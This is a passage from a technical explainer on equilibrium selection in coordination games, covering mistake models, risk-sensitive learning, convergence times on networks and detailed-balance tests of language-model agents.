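Moving from convention 1 to convention 2 has a resistance of ½ × 1 × 1/8 = 1/16. These are the lowest-resistance exits from the three conventions, and every tree includes an exit from each convention except its target. The total resistance is therefore 1/16 + 0.9 = 0.9625 for convention 2, 1/16 + 0.4 = 0.4625 for convention 3, and at least 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 for convention 1. Convention 3 has the lowest total, so the logit rule selects it. In a large population with little noise, convention 3 is roughly exp(0.5β*N*) times as common as convention 2.

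A third rule, probit choice, gives the same answer as the logit rule. *Stochastic stability in asymmetric binary choice coordination games* (Staudigl, 2012) also covers this rule, in which agents misjudge payoffs by normally distributed errors. The resistance to a mistake (the exponential rate at which its probability falls as noise vanishes) is then half the square of the payoff lost.

| Rule | Cost of a mistake | Total for convention 2 | Total for convention 3 | Selected |
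|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform mistakes | 1 | 0.500 | 0.525 | 2 |
| Logit | payoff lost | 0.963 | 0.463 | 3 |
| Probit | ½ × (payoff lost)² | 0.921 | 0.288 | 3 |

Even a slight link between mistakes and payoffs changes the result. Suppose each mistake adds to the total the payoff lost, raised to some power. A power of 0 gives uniform mistakes, and a power of 1 gives the logit rule. Convention 2 has the lower total only for powers below about 0.03.

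### A game without a potential

The formula for long-run shares under the logit rule required a potential, and Young's game has none. Suppose two players start with one on option 1 and the other on option 2, and take turns switching until they have passed through all six mismatched pairs and returned to the start:

(1, 2) → (3, 2) → (3, 1) → (2, 1) → (2, 3) → (1, 3) → (1, 2).

The switching players gain 5, −5, 5, 5, −5 and 5, which adds up to 10. A game has a potential only if the gains over every round trip add up to zero, so this game, like matching pennies, does not have one.

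A quicker way to test whether a symmetric game with three options has a potential is to compare two sums of payoffs. The payoffs of 1 against 2, 2 against 3, and 3 against 1 add up to 0 + 5 + 0 = 5. The payoffs of 2 against 1, 3 against 2, and 1 against 3 add up to 5 + 5 + 0 = 10. A game has a potential only if the sums are equal, so this game has none. *Large Deviations and Stochastic Stability in the Small Noise Double Limit, II* (Sandholm and Staudigl, 2014) calls the first sum minus the second the skew of the game, which is −5 here.

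The tree method works with or without a potential, but the most likely routes between conventions can be more complicated without one. Sandholm and Staudigl solve the logit case for three-option coordination games that meet two conditions. Some mix of all three options must make them equally good, and whenever opponents switch to an option, its payoff must rise relative to both of the others. In the games they study that have a potential, no route between two conventions is more likely than the direct one, in which agents use only the two options involved. In games with a skew, the most likely route may start with errors towards the third option and pass through a state in which agents use all three.

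Young's game meets neither condition. For example, when opponents move from option 1 to option 2, option 2's payoff lead over option 3 shrinks from 5 to 2. Their explicit solutions do not apply, so the costs above come from comparing the routes directly. Hwang and Rey-Bellet allow any number of options but also assume that an option gains on all others when opponents switch to it. They show that, in large populations that meet this and some technical conditions, the most likely escape from a convention is through repeated mistakes of a single kind.

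### Choosing mistake rates to fit the answer

If the selected convention depends on which mistakes are rare, a modeller could get any desired result by choosing the mistake rates. Bergin and Lipman (1996) prove this in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, where mistake rates can differ between states and approach zero at different speeds. For any long-run outcome of the process without mistakes, including any strict equilibrium, some choice of small mistake rates brings the population arbitrarily close to that outcome.

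Their worked example has different payoffs from the running stag hunt but the same tipping points. It takes errors by 60% of the population to leave all-hare and 40% to leave all-stag, so uniform mistakes select all-hare. The result can change if the mistake rate is ε where hare is the better choice and ε<sup>*a*</sup> where stag is. With *N* hunters, the mistakes needed to leave all-stag then have a joint probability of about ε<sup>0.4*aN*</sup>, compared with ε<sup>0.6*N*</sup> for all-hare, so a large population selects all-stag if *a* is above 1.5. For example, with ten hunters and mistake rates of 1% in the hare region and 0.01% in the stag region (*a* = 2), the four mistakes needed to leave all-stag have a joint probability of about 10<sup>−16</sup>, compared with about 10<sup>−12</sup> for the six needed to leave all-hare.

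The argument requires mistake rates that approach zero at different speeds. If agents at all-hare always made mistakes ten times as often as agents at all-stag, the selected convention would not change, because a constant factor does not affect the number of mistakes needed to move from one convention to another.

In Young's game, even convention 1 can be stochastically stable, although it has the lowest payoff and is the easiest to leave. Suppose the mistake rate is ε<sup>7</sup> where option 1 is the best reply and ε everywhere else. This raises the resistance to leaving convention 1 from 1/8 to 7/8. Convention 1 then has the lowest total resistance, at 1.233, compared with 1.250 for convention 2 and 1.275 for convention 3. But if ε is 1%, ε<sup>7</sup> is one in 100 trillion, and it is hard to think of agents whose mistake rates would differ that much between conventions.

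The theorem therefore does not make every convention equally plausible, but anyone who predicts a convention needs to justify the mistake rates behind the prediction. Bergin and Lipman conclude that researchers need a concrete model of what mistakes are and why they happen. The logit rule is one such model, since it derives all the rates from the payoffs and a single number, β. A measured response curve removes the need to assume the rates, because it contains them. With three options, an experimenter would need to measure the probability of each choice for every combination of counts.

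### What people's mistakes depend on

The mistake rate could depend on how much payoff an agent would lose by making the mistake, as the logit rule assumes, or on how well the agent is already doing, as Bergin and Lipman suggest. If mistakes are experiments, agents who already earn the highest payoff in the game have no reason to make them, while agents stuck in a worse convention might try something new in the hope of reaching a better one.

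In the stag hunt, the two kinds of noise could favour different conventions. An agent loses less from a mistake when everyone hunts stag than when everyone hunts hare, so the logit rule implies more mistakes at all-stag and favours all-hare. But agents also earn more at all-stag. If satisfied agents experiment less, mistakes are rarer there, which could favour all-stag instead.

Laboratory experiments with people contain evidence for both ideas. Hwang and Rey-Bellet summarize three of them:

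- Mäs and Nax (2016) found that people departed from the best reply more often after their payoff had fallen in the previous period.
- Lim and Neary (2016) found that people's mistakes depended on the payoff they would have got from the best reply.
- Hwang and co-authors (2018) found more departures among people whose best reply had a lower expected payoff. A logistic regression on payoff differences also supported mistakes that depend on payoffs.

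All three results are evidence against uniform mistakes. Hwang and Rey-Bellet count them as support for the broad class of rules that includes the logit rule, but the results on past payoffs and best-reply payoffs concern how well people were doing, which fits Bergin and Lipman's suggestion at least as well. The distinction would probably matter less in Young's game, because conventions with higher payoffs also have a larger minimum loss from a mistake. That loss is 1 at convention 1, 2 at convention 2 and 3 at convention 3.

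Two theoretical papers show that the long-run outcome can depend on what makes mistakes more or less likely. Bilancini and Boncinelli (2020) study a stag hunt in which agents who earned more in the past make fewer mistakes. The payoff-dominant convention emerges if partners stay together long enough, while the safe convention can emerge if they change often. In *State-Dependent Stochastic Stability and the Non-Existence of Conventions*, Ille assumes that agents make fewer mistakes when a mistake would lower their payoff more. In symmetric games with two options, this selects the same convention as uniform mistakes. But Ille also argues that agents will choose nearly at random when a mistake would barely lower their payoff, so a population with two about equally robust conventions may hover around a mixture of the two and never settle on either.

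### Agents with an attitude to risk

So far, agents have compared average payoffs. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, change how agents value an uncertain payoff and leave the mistakes as they were. The value of an option is

(1/θ) × ln(average of exp(θ × payoff)),

where θ is the agent's attitude to risk. A positive θ gives more weight to the best outcomes, a negative θ gives more weight to the worst, and as θ approaches zero the value approaches the average payoff.

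In the running stag hunt, a hunter who thinks a partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare values stag at 2.5 when θ = 0. The value rises to 3.10 when θ = 0.2 and falls to 1.90 when θ = −0.2. Hare is always worth 3. The share of stag hunters needed to make stag the better choice is 60% at θ = 0, 48% at θ = 0.2 and 71% at θ = −0.2.

Mohammadi and colleagues prove that for two-option games in which the payoff-dominant convention differs from the one with the better worst case, each noise rule has a single cutoff for θ. A large population selects the payoff-dominant convention if θ is above the cutoff and the safer one if it is below. The cutoff can differ between the rules; in the running stag hunt, it is about 0.16 with uniform mistakes and 0.25 with the logit rule. A population with θ = 0.2 would therefore select all-stag under uniform mistakes and all-hare under the logit rule. The two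 rules can lead to different conventions here, even with two options and random pairing, because the value of stag no longer rises linearly with the share of stag hunters.

For games with more options, the paper covers only uniform mistakes. If agents are sufficiently risk-seeking, a convention is selected when its payoff is higher than any payoff the other options can give. Convention 3 in Young's game meets this condition because its payoff is 8 and the other options give at most 7. The theorem guarantees that it is selected in large populations when θ is above ln 2, or about 0.69. The switch from convention 2 to convention 3 actually happens at a much lower θ, about 0.024. An agent with that θ values an even chance of 8 or 0 at 4.19 instead of 4, so a very slight taste for risk is enough to change the result for uniform mistakes.

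The paper also simulates two groups of 100 agents that prefer different conventions. As one group becomes more risk-seeking, more runs end at the convention that gives that group a higher payoff. These runs show which convention the groups reach first, but they provide little evidence about the long run. Each starts from an even split and lasts 1,500 revisions, and with a mistake probability of about 0.005%, most runs contain no mistakes.

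When agents differ in their attitude to risk, the population may not settle on a common choice. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang, 2026) studies 100 agents with uniform mistakes and two options, A and B. Two agents who both choose A earn 4 each, and two who both choose B earn 2 each. If they choose differently, the one who chooses A earns 0 and the one who chooses B earns 3. Thirty agents are strongly risk-seeking (θ = 2) and prefer A once about 2% of the population chooses it. The other 70 are risk-averse (θ = −0.5) and prefer A only when about 88% choose it.

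This population can settle at all-A, at all-B, or in a split where the 30 choose A and the 70 choose B. It takes 3 mistakes to get from all-B to the split and 28 to get back. It takes 13 to get from all-A to the split and 58 to get back. The minimum tree rooted at the split therefore requires 3 + 13 = 16 mistakes, compared with 13 + 28 = 41 for all-B and 3 + 58 = 61 for all-A. The split has the lowest total, so it is stochastically stable, although its average payoff of 1.97 is lower than that of either uniform choice.

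Someone who designs or trains the agents could change their attitude to risk. If all 100 agents start out neutral, all-B is the selected state. Raising θ to 2 for at least 34 of them makes it all-A. Changing between 6 and 32 agents produces the split instead, and making those agents even more risk-seeking does not lead to all-A. A designer who instead adds new risk-seeking agents to the original 100 needs at least 51 to make all-A the selected state.

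## How long selection takes on a ring and in a crowd

Suppose 100 hunters all start on stag and revise one at a time by the logit rule. Each earns the average payoff against the other 99 in a crowd, or against two neighbours on a ring. In the long run, all-hare is exp(50β) times as likely as all-stag in both populations. But at β = 2, it takes roughly a dozen revisions per agent for most of the ring to be hunting hare, and about 180 million per agent for most of the crowd.

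### Leaving all-stag in a crowd

In a large crowd where a share *x* hunts stag, the potential per agent is about *x*² + 1.5(1 − *x*)². It equals 1 at all-stag, falls to 0.6 when 60% hunt stag, and then rises to 1.5 at all-hare. Hunters who revise one at a time must pass through the low point, where the potential of the whole population is 0.4*N* below its value at all-stag. The long-run share of time spent in a state is proportional to exp(β × potential), so at low noise the wait to get from all-stag to all-hare grows like exp(0.4β*N*).

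Adding up the payoffs lost along the way, as for Young's three-option game, also gives 0.4*N*. For *N* = 100 and β = 2, the exponent is 80, and exp(80) is about 5 × 10<sup>34</sup>.

Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2012), in *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games*, prove a general version for potential games. They study the mixing time, the time a population needs, from any start, for its chance of being in any set of states to come within 25 percentage points of the long-run share. When β is large, the mixing time grows exponentially in β times the largest drop in potential that the population cannot avoid. In a crowd, that drop is greatest when neither option is risk-dominant, as with two equally good names. If every player has an option that is best whatever the others do, the mixing time stays below a fixed bound for every β.

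### One mistake on a ring

On the ring, a hunter between two stag hunters loses 2 by switching to hare, so it switches with probability of about exp(−2β). Each of its neighbours then has one stag hunter and one hare hunter beside it, and gains by switching too, because stag earns 2.5 on average and hare earns 3. At very low noise, a neighbour revises before the first hunter goes back to stag with probability 2/3. Once two adjacent hunters have chosen hare, each earns more by staying with it, and the group grows at both ends.

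The wait for a mistake that spreads is therefore about 1.5 × exp(2β) revisions, whatever the size of the ring. At β = 2, the exponent is 4, compared with 80 for the crowd. At this noise level, the borders sometimes move backwards, because a hunter on the border picks hare only 73% of the time. About half of all first mistakes die out, but several groups start in different places and merge. Treating their growth as steady gives the estimate of a dozen revisions per agent.

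Wider neighbourhoods make the first step harder. If each hunter responds to the two nearest hunters on each side, hare is the better choice only when at least two of those four hunt hare. The first hunter to switch by mistake loses 2 in payoff and the second loses 0.75, so at low noise the wait grows like exp(2.75β), and the exponent still does not depend on *N*.

Ellison (1993) drew attention to this contrast in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, using uniform mistakes. He found that history largely determines play in large populations where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone. On a ring where players respond only to those within a fixed distance, the wait for selection stays bounded as the population grows. The survey *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) explains that this happens because a player does best to choose the risk-dominant option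 when half of its neighbours do, so a small cluster can take over the whole ring.

### Counting the mixed states

The figure of exp(80) greatly overstates the crowd's wait at β = 2, because it comes from comparing all-stag with one particular arrangement of 60 stag hunters and 40 hare hunters. The crowd can cross through any of the more than 10<sup>28</sup> such arrangements.

Including the number of arrangements changes both ends of the journey. At β = 2, a crowd near all-stag fluctuates around 97.8% stag hunters, and the point of no return is at 67.2%. Between these two points:

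1. The potential falls by 0.344 per agent, which adds 2 × 0.344 = 0.687 to the exponent.
2. The logarithm of the number of arrangements rises from 0.107 to 0.633 per agent, which subtracts 0.526.
3. The difference is 0.161 per agent, or about 16 for 100 agents.

The correction is just as important in a larger crowd, because both terms grow in proportion to *N*. It matters less when β is higher, because β multiplies only the first term. Sandholm proves a limit theorem in which the number of arrangements drops out, but it applies as the noise goes to zero.

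The exponent still leaves out the factor that multiplies the exponential. With two options, we can calculate the average wait exactly from the chances that the number of agents using one option rises or falls at each count. The last column of the table gives the approximate wait until most of the 100 hunters hunt hare.

| Precision (β) | Chance of leaving all-stag at a revision | Low-noise exponent | Exponent with arrangements counted | Revisions per agent |
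|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 40 | none | 6 |
| 1.5 | 4.7% | 60 | 1.6 | 130 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 80 | 16 | 180 million |
| 3 | 0.25% | 120 | 54 | 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

### Fast selection in a noisy crowd

At β = 1 the exponent disappears because the crowd has no resting point near all-stag. Whenever more than about 6% of the crowd hunts stag, that share is expected to fall, so the population can move from stag to hare without a rare run of mistakes.

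Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, work out when selection is fast, meaning that the expected number of revisions per agent before a majority switches stays bounded as the population grows. Their agents choose between two options by the logit rule, revise one at a time, and all start on the option that is not risk-dominant. For any payoff advantage, selection is fast above a critical noise level, and below that level the wait is exponential in *N*. If agents at the old convention err more than about 12% of the time, selection is fast however small the advantage. In the running stag hunt, the critical value of β is about 1.38, where the error rate is 6%.

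Kreindler and Young report typical waits of 20 to 50 revisions per agent when the initial error rate is about 5% and the new option is sufficiently better. These waits are similar to those in models with local interaction. The noise can also come from lasting differences between agents. If each agent has a fixed leaning drawn from a suitable distribution, a large population behaves as if its members followed the logit rule with errors.

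"Slow" describes how the wait grows with *N*, so a small population can still switch quickly. The stag hunt in the running example is on the slow side of the threshold at β = 1.5, yet 100 hunters need only 130 revisions each. With 1,000 hunters, the exponent in the wait would be 16 instead of 1.6. At β = 2, 20 hunters need about 470 revisions each.

### Which networks are slow

Most networks lie between a ring and a crowd. Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, calculate the low-noise exponent for several kinds of network. Their agents follow the logit rule with payoffs summed over links, and they count time from the worst possible start until every agent has adopted the risk-dominant option.

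| Network | Exponent as the population grows |
|---|---|
| Agents in a space of fixed dimension, linked only to others nearby | stays bounded |
| Grid with extra links, mostly to agents fairly close by | grows at least like log *N* ÷ log log *N* |
| Grid with extra links, many of them to distant agents | grows at least in proportion to *N* |
| Random network with the same number of links for everyone | grows at least in proportion to *N* |

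The three results on growth hold only if the payoffs do not favour the winning option too strongly. On random networks, the running example of the stag hunt meets this condition whenever each hunter has at least three neighbours.

Links between nearby hunters help hare spread. On a square grid where each hunter has four neighbours, hare is the better choice for anyone with at least two hare-hunting neighbours. Without mistakes, a rectangular block of hare hunters stops growing, because each hunter just outside it has only one neighbour in the block. If one of these outside hunters switches to hare by mistake, the hunters on either side gain a second hare neighbour, and a whole new row can fill in. Mistakes can also shrink the block, but once it exceeds a certain size, which does not depend on *N*, it usually keeps growing. In a random network, a cluster of hare hunters has too many links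 to outsiders to grow this way.

In the networks in the table's second row, the new option spreads much as it does on a grid and stalls only at the very end, in small, tightly connected groups, so an observer who counted a 90% majority as success might see no delay. Kreindler and Young point out that a bounded exponent does not guarantee a short wait, because at very low noise even the first mistake takes extremely long to occur.

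Selection on a well-connected network can also be slow under rules other than the logit rule. Montanari and Saberi prove that the wait is exponential in *N* for a broad class of noisy best-reply rules, including those in which agents revise simultaneously, on networks where every small group has many neighbours outside it.

### Radius and coradius

Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability...*, uses two counts of mistakes, the radius and the coradius, to study which convention is selected and how quickly. Norman (2003), in *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, sets out their definitions. The radius of a convention is the smallest number of mistakes that can take a population out of the region from which best replies lead back to that convention. The coradius is the number of mistakes needed to reach the convention from the worst starting point.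 If the radius is larger than the coradius, the convention is stochastically stable, and with mistake rate ε the expected wait to reach it is at most of order 1 ÷ ε<sup>coradius</sup>.

For all-hare in a crowd of 100, the radius is 60 and the coradius is 40. On the ring, one mistake is enough to get from all-stag to all-hare, so the coradius is 1. The radius is 50, because any two adjacent hare hunters keep hunting hare and the rest then switch back to it, so leaving all-hare requires at least every second hunter to switch to stag. All-hare is selected in both cases, but the wait is of order 1 ÷ ε<sup>40</sup> in the crowd and 1 ÷ ε on the ring.

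The test can replace the comparison of trees. In Young's three-option game with 1,000 agents, convention 2 has a radius of 400 and a coradius of 375, so uniform mistakes select it because the radius is larger. The coradius also gives a bound on the wait of order 1 ÷ ε<sup>375</sup>, which is so large that this selection would matter little in practice.

A population can reach a convention sooner if it can rest in intermediate states on the way. Suppose the move takes six mistakes, but the population can rest after the second and the fourth, in states that each take two mistakes to leave. It can then wait in each state for the next pair of mistakes. Ellison's modified coradius subtracts the radius of each intermediate state, which is the number of mistakes needed to leave it. This gives 6 − 2 − 2 = 2, so the wait is of order 1 ÷ ε² instead of 1 ÷ ε<sup>6</sup>. Norman extends the theorem to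 mistakes that depend on payoffs. Counting mistakes is then not enough, and the modeller first has to find the most probable route.

Weidenholzer warns that with three or more options, the network can also change which convention wins. In Young's game on a ring where each agent has two neighbours, a single mistake towards option 3 can spread through a population at convention 2, because an agent between one playing 2 and one playing 3 earns 6.5 from option 3 and 6 from option 2. For the same reason, a group of agents playing 2 shrinks from its ends when surrounded by agents playing 3. Uniform mistakes therefore select convention 3 on a long ring, although they select convention 2 in a crowd.

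Local spread can also make the prediction depend less on the type of noise. *Contagion and Equilibrium Selection in Networks* (Opolot, 2016) keeps the noise fixed while the network grows, and finds that an option that spreads by best replies from a small group is selected under different models of mistakes. A designer who knows the payoffs can choose a network in which at least one option spreads this way.

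### Model replacement as a time limit

AI agents can revise much more often than people, but this makes selection fast enough to matter only if the number of revisions needed is moderate. If each agent reconsiders once a minute at β = 2, a crowd of 20 takes about eight hours on average to leave all-stag, while a crowd of 100 takes about 350 years. Amazon's cloud service guaranteed that Claude Opus 4.7 would be available for twelve months. For the crowd of 100 to leave all-stag within that time on average, each agent would have to revise almost six times a second.

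Faster revision also only slightly increases how large a crowd can be and still switch in a given time. At this noise level, every 14 additional agents multiply the wait by about ten. At one revision a minute, the largest crowd that could be expected to switch within a year has just over 60 agents. If agents revised ten times as fast, that limit would rise only to the high seventies.

When selection is slow, a new model changes the agents' response curve before selection finishes. If the agents' saved memories carry over the old convention, the population starts again from all-stag with a new average wait. Very little progress is lost, because a crowd that has stayed near all-stag for a year is no closer to the tipping point than it was at the start.

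The noisiest model in a series can therefore affect which convention a crowd ends up with more than all the others together. With one revision a minute at β = 2, a crowd of 100 has about a 0.3% chance of switching to all-hare in a year. If one release lowered β to 1.5, the average wait for the switch would drop to a little over two hours. After the switch, a crowd running later models with β = 2 would start at all-hare and almost certainly stay there.

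### Mistakes that agents make together

These waiting times assume that agents make mistakes independently. Leaving all-stag in a crowd of 100 takes 40 mistakes at low noise, and at β = 2, once about 33 agents hunt hare, the crowd tends to keep moving toward hare. Agents that run on the same model choose each action with the same probability when they get the same prompt, but their errors are still independent if the software samples each answer separately. Errors coincide when a shared cause changes many agents' probabilities at once, such as a faulty instruction sent to all of them or an input that triggers the same flaw in their shared weights. At temperature zero, identical prompts can also produce identical errors.

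A calculation with assumed rates shows how much simultaneous errors could matter. Let β = 2, and let each agent revise its choice once per round. Suppose that once in 10,000 rounds a bad prompt makes every agent choose at random for that round. About half the crowd then hunts hare, and the rest switch to hare through ordinary best replies. The average wait for the crowd to move from stag to hare falls from 180 million rounds to about 10,000, but each agent's error rate at all-stag rises only from 1.799% to 1.803%. No realistic test of single agents would detect that change, so an experimenter would have to record how often agents err at the same time.

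Shared faults can also change the long-run prediction. At β = 2, a fault that moves half the crowd to the other option dislodges all-stag but not all-hare, because all-hare falls only when about two thirds hunt stag. Faults of that size strengthen the usual prediction of hare. If faults instead move 80% of the crowd, equally often in both directions, they overturn both conventions equally easily. The population then spends about half its time at each, and the 40 and 60 independent mistakes no longer determine the outcome. On the ring, shared faults would speed up the move to hare much less, since one agent's mistake is enough to start it.

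## Testing whether agents' transitions are reversible

For the two hunters, exp(β × potential) gave the long-run shares because every move happened as often as its reverse. This balance restricts the transition probabilities, so an experimenter can test for it without knowing the payoffs or the potential.

### The loop test

Take three states *a*, *b* and *c* of a reversible process. The share of time at *a* times the chance of moving to *b* equals the share at *b* times the chance of moving back, and the same holds for the other two pairs. Multiplying the three equations cancels the shares and leaves

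P(*a* → *b*) × P(*b* → *c*) × P(*c* → *a*) = P(*a* → *c*) × P(*c* → *b*) × P(*b* → *a*).

In a reversible process, the product of the transition probabilities around any loop of states is the same in both directions. Conversely, if every state can reach every other and every loop passes this test, the process is reversible. The ratio of two states' long-run shares can then be calculated from the transitions along any path between them, since all paths give the same ratio.

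Matching pennies fails the reversibility test. Under the logit rule at β = 1, a losing player switches sides in 88% of revisions, and a winning player in 12%. Around the loop of four switches, the product of the transition probabilities in one direction is exp(8), or about 3,000, times the product in the other. The long-run shares don't show this difference, because by symmetry the players spend 25% of the time in each of the four states. It appears only in the transitions, where each move in the favoured direction makes up 11% of all revisions and each reverse move 1.5%.

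A count of adopters that changes by at most one at a time has no loops, so it automatically passes a test for reversibility. An informative test needs at least three states that an agent or a population can cycle through.

### Words whose letters add up to 100

Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, applied the test to single agents built on language models. In their main task, the model receives a word whose letters add up to 100, counting A as 1 and Z as 26, and has to produce another word with the same total. Given WIZARDS, for example, it might answer BUZZY. The answer becomes the agent's new state. They estimate the transition probability from one word to another as the share of attempts from the first that produce the second.

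GPT-5 Nano produced 645 different valid words in 20,000 generations. 630 of these words can all be reached from one another, so the agent has a single stationary distribution. The data contained 140 sets of three words in which all six transitions occurred. In these sets, the products of the transition probabilities around the loop in each direction agreed within sampling error, as detailed balance requires.

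The researchers also fitted a number to each word, called its potential, so that transitions go from high to low potential as consistently as possible. The agent therefore favours words with low potential, a sign convention taken from physics. If the agent is reversible, the difference between two words' potentials equals the logarithm of the ratio of the transition probabilities in the two directions. The correlation between these two quantities was 0.77 for GPT-5 Nano.

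A second agent used several language models to propose formulas to fit a set of measurements. Its prompts contained an earlier formula and feedback on how well it fitted. Song and colleagues recorded 50,228 transitions among 7,484 formulas. The 620 testable loops were consistent with detailed balance, with a correlation of 0.92. The formulas the agent favoured did not always fit the measurements better, so its potential measured the models' tendencies rather than success at the task.

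The potential is fitted to the same data it is compared with, so some correlation is inevitable. The researchers therefore refitted the potential to two artificial versions of each data set. One kept the number of transitions from each state but scrambled their destinations, and the other drew new transitions from a process built to satisfy detailed balance. They also ran agents that should fail the test. In these agents, a model read a string of random integers and predicted the next one, and its prediction seeded a new random string.

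| Agent | Pairs compared | Scrambled | Measured | Balanced by construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas, several models | 1,317 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Words adding up to 100, GPT-5 Nano | 329 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Five-letter words starting with S, Qwen | 240 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Numbers whose digits add up to 15, Qwen | 15 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Words adding up to a multiple of 10, Qwen | 7 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
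| Random strings, GPT-5 Nano | 455 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Random strings, Qwen | 172 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.95 |

The random-string agent built on GPT-5 Nano also failed the loop test, so not every agent passes it. The formula agent comes closest to perfect balance. The evidence from Qwen is weaker because the results for two of its three tasks use 15 and 7 pairs, and the third has a correlation of 0.58, not far above the 0.43 of the agent that should fail.

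### Loops that could not be tested

Two of the three models that played the main word game produced few different valid words in 20,000 generations each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced five and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 13. Claude's only transitions in both directions were between ATTITUDE and three other words. These transitions form a star without loops, and a potential fits a star perfectly whatever the transition probabilities are. When the researchers started 100 short chains for each model from other words and from strings such as ZZXX, 89 of Claude's and 99 of Gemini's reached ATTITUDE within ten steps.

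GPT-5 Nano explored more, but 8,805 pairs of words appeared in one direction only, compared with the 329 pairs in the table. Leaving out the one-way pairs biases the test towards finding detailed balance. Suppose three words form a loop in which each transition has a probability of 30% in one direction and 1% in the other. The products of the probabilities in the two directions then differ by a factor of 27,000. GPT-5 Nano generated about 31 answers per word on average, so all three rare transitions would appear only about 2% of the time, and the test would usually exclude the loop. Song and colleagues checked the one-way pairs against a bound and found most of them compatible with the fitted potential, but most of those transitions had occurred only once.

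The fit also weakened somewhat when the researchers kept only the roughly 600 pairs of formulas with the most samples. The correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.82, and the deviations became slightly larger than sampling error would explain. They attribute this to fitting the potential to all the data at once, but a small real departure from balance would have the same effect.

Song and colleagues suggest that language models may have implicitly learned potential functions instead of sets of rules. The test cannot establish this, because much simpler behaviour also passes it. An agent that ignored the word in its prompt and always drew its next word from the same probability distribution would be reversible, and its potential would reflect only how likely it was to choose each word.

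One of their derivations could help people who design agents. If an agent samples several answers and moves only when at least *n* of them agree, this raises the ratio between the two transition probabilities to roughly the power *n*, provided the probabilities are small. The effect is the same as multiplying β by *n*. A balanced loop stays balanced, but any imbalance is also raised to roughly the power *n*.

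In each of these chains, one agent responds to its own last output. A population can be irreversible even if each of its members passes the test. In matching pennies, a player whose opponent never changes its action has only two states and therefore no loop. The circulation arises only when both players revise their actions.

### Agents that revise together

Two agents each earn 1 if they say the same word and nothing if they differ. If they revise one at a time by the logit rule, mismatches disappear as β grows. If they always revise together, each responds to what the other said last time. When they are mismatched, each agent's best reply is to switch words, which produces the opposite mismatch. A matched pair is as likely to become mismatched as a mismatched pair is to match, so the agents spend half their time mismatched at every value of β.

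| Precision (β) | Always together | Together nine times in ten | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 47% | 27% |
| 5 | 50% | 10% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 50% | 0.09% | 0.005% |

The middle column shows that occasional solo revisions are enough to make mismatches vanish in the limit. At moderate noise, though, mismatches are still far more common than when agents always revise one at a time.

The pair that always revises together passes the loop test. Its chain is reversible, but all four states have equal long-run shares instead of shares proportional to exp(β × potential). In any game that adds up two-player potential games over links, simultaneous revision also changes the long-run shares but keeps the process reversible. Two hunters who always revise together at β = 1 spend 51% of the time both hunting hare, 8% both hunting stag and 41% mismatched, compared with 68%, 25% and 7% when they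 take turns.

In other potential games, simultaneous revision destroys reversibility as well. Suppose three agents each earn 1 if all of them choose A and nothing otherwise. The process is reversible when they take turns, but when they always revise together, the loop from AAA to AAB to BBB and back to AAA is exp(β) times as likely as the same loop in reverse, or about 2.7 times as likely at β = 1.

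### Records that drop their oldest entry

An agent that remembers only its last two words can move from the record AA to AB by saying B. It cannot move straight back, because the next record has to start with B. It can therefore follow the loop from AA to AB to BA to AA, but not in reverse. The same problem arises in Young's adaptive play and with any language model whose software deletes the oldest messages from its prompt.

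This irreversibility comes from how the record is updated and need not mean that the agent's choices cycle. For example, an agent that chooses every word by tossing a fair coin fails the loop test if its state is its last two words, even though any sequence of words is as likely as its reverse. If the software deleted a random entry instead of the oldest one, and the agent responded only to the number of A entries, that number would change by at most one at each step and the process would be reversible.

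Leaving memory out of the state does not solve the problem. If an agent chooses between two words, A and B, and an observer records only the latest one, the number of switches from A to B will always be within one of the number from B to A, whatever the agent remembers. The record looks balanced, but the agent's next choice depends on more than the last word, so the long-run formula for a memoryless agent may not apply.

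The order of messages can change how real models respond. Li, Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, sent five prewritten questions to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in one order and then in the opposite order. GPT-2 answered several of the questions differently in the two runs. This was a single illustration, but it shows why a count of the messages an agent has received may not be enough to describe its state.

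### Unequal influence

Physicists call an interaction nonreciprocal when A's effect on B differs from B's effect on A. In *Nonreciprocal many-body physics*, Fruchart and Vitelli (2026) distinguish influence that differs only in strength, influence that runs in one direction, and influence with opposite signs, as when predators chase prey that flee. With opposite signs, there may be no state that suits both sides, and the two can cycle through the same states. Matching pennies is a game of this kind.

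A difference in how strongly agents influence each other is enough to make a population's transitions irreversible. Suppose two agents, A and B, revise their choice of word one at a time. A says a certain word 60% of the time when B says it and 40% of the time when B does not, while B says it 90% of the time when A says it and 10% of the time when A does not.

1. B's choice multiplies A's odds of saying the word by 2.25, from 2/3 to 3/2.
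2. A's choice multiplies B's odds by 81, from 1/9 to 9.
3. The loop in which A switches, B follows, A switches back and B follows again is therefore 81 ÷ 2.25 = 36 times as likely as its reverse.

When the two agents fall out of agreement, A is the one who switched in four cases out of five. B makes the switch that restores agreement in three cases out of five, so if the process ran backwards, B would usually break the agreement.

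This calculation also provides a practical test. With two options, no memory and one revision at a time, a population is reversible if, for every pair of agents and whatever the rest are doing, each agent's choice multiplies the other's odds by the same factor. An experimenter can measure these factors by prompting the agents separately, without waiting for a population to complete any loops. Copies of one model with the same prompt always pass if they respond only to how many others hold an option. Two different models pass only if their factors are equal. Even copies of one model can fail if they respond to the average of their neighbours' choices and some have more neighbours than others.

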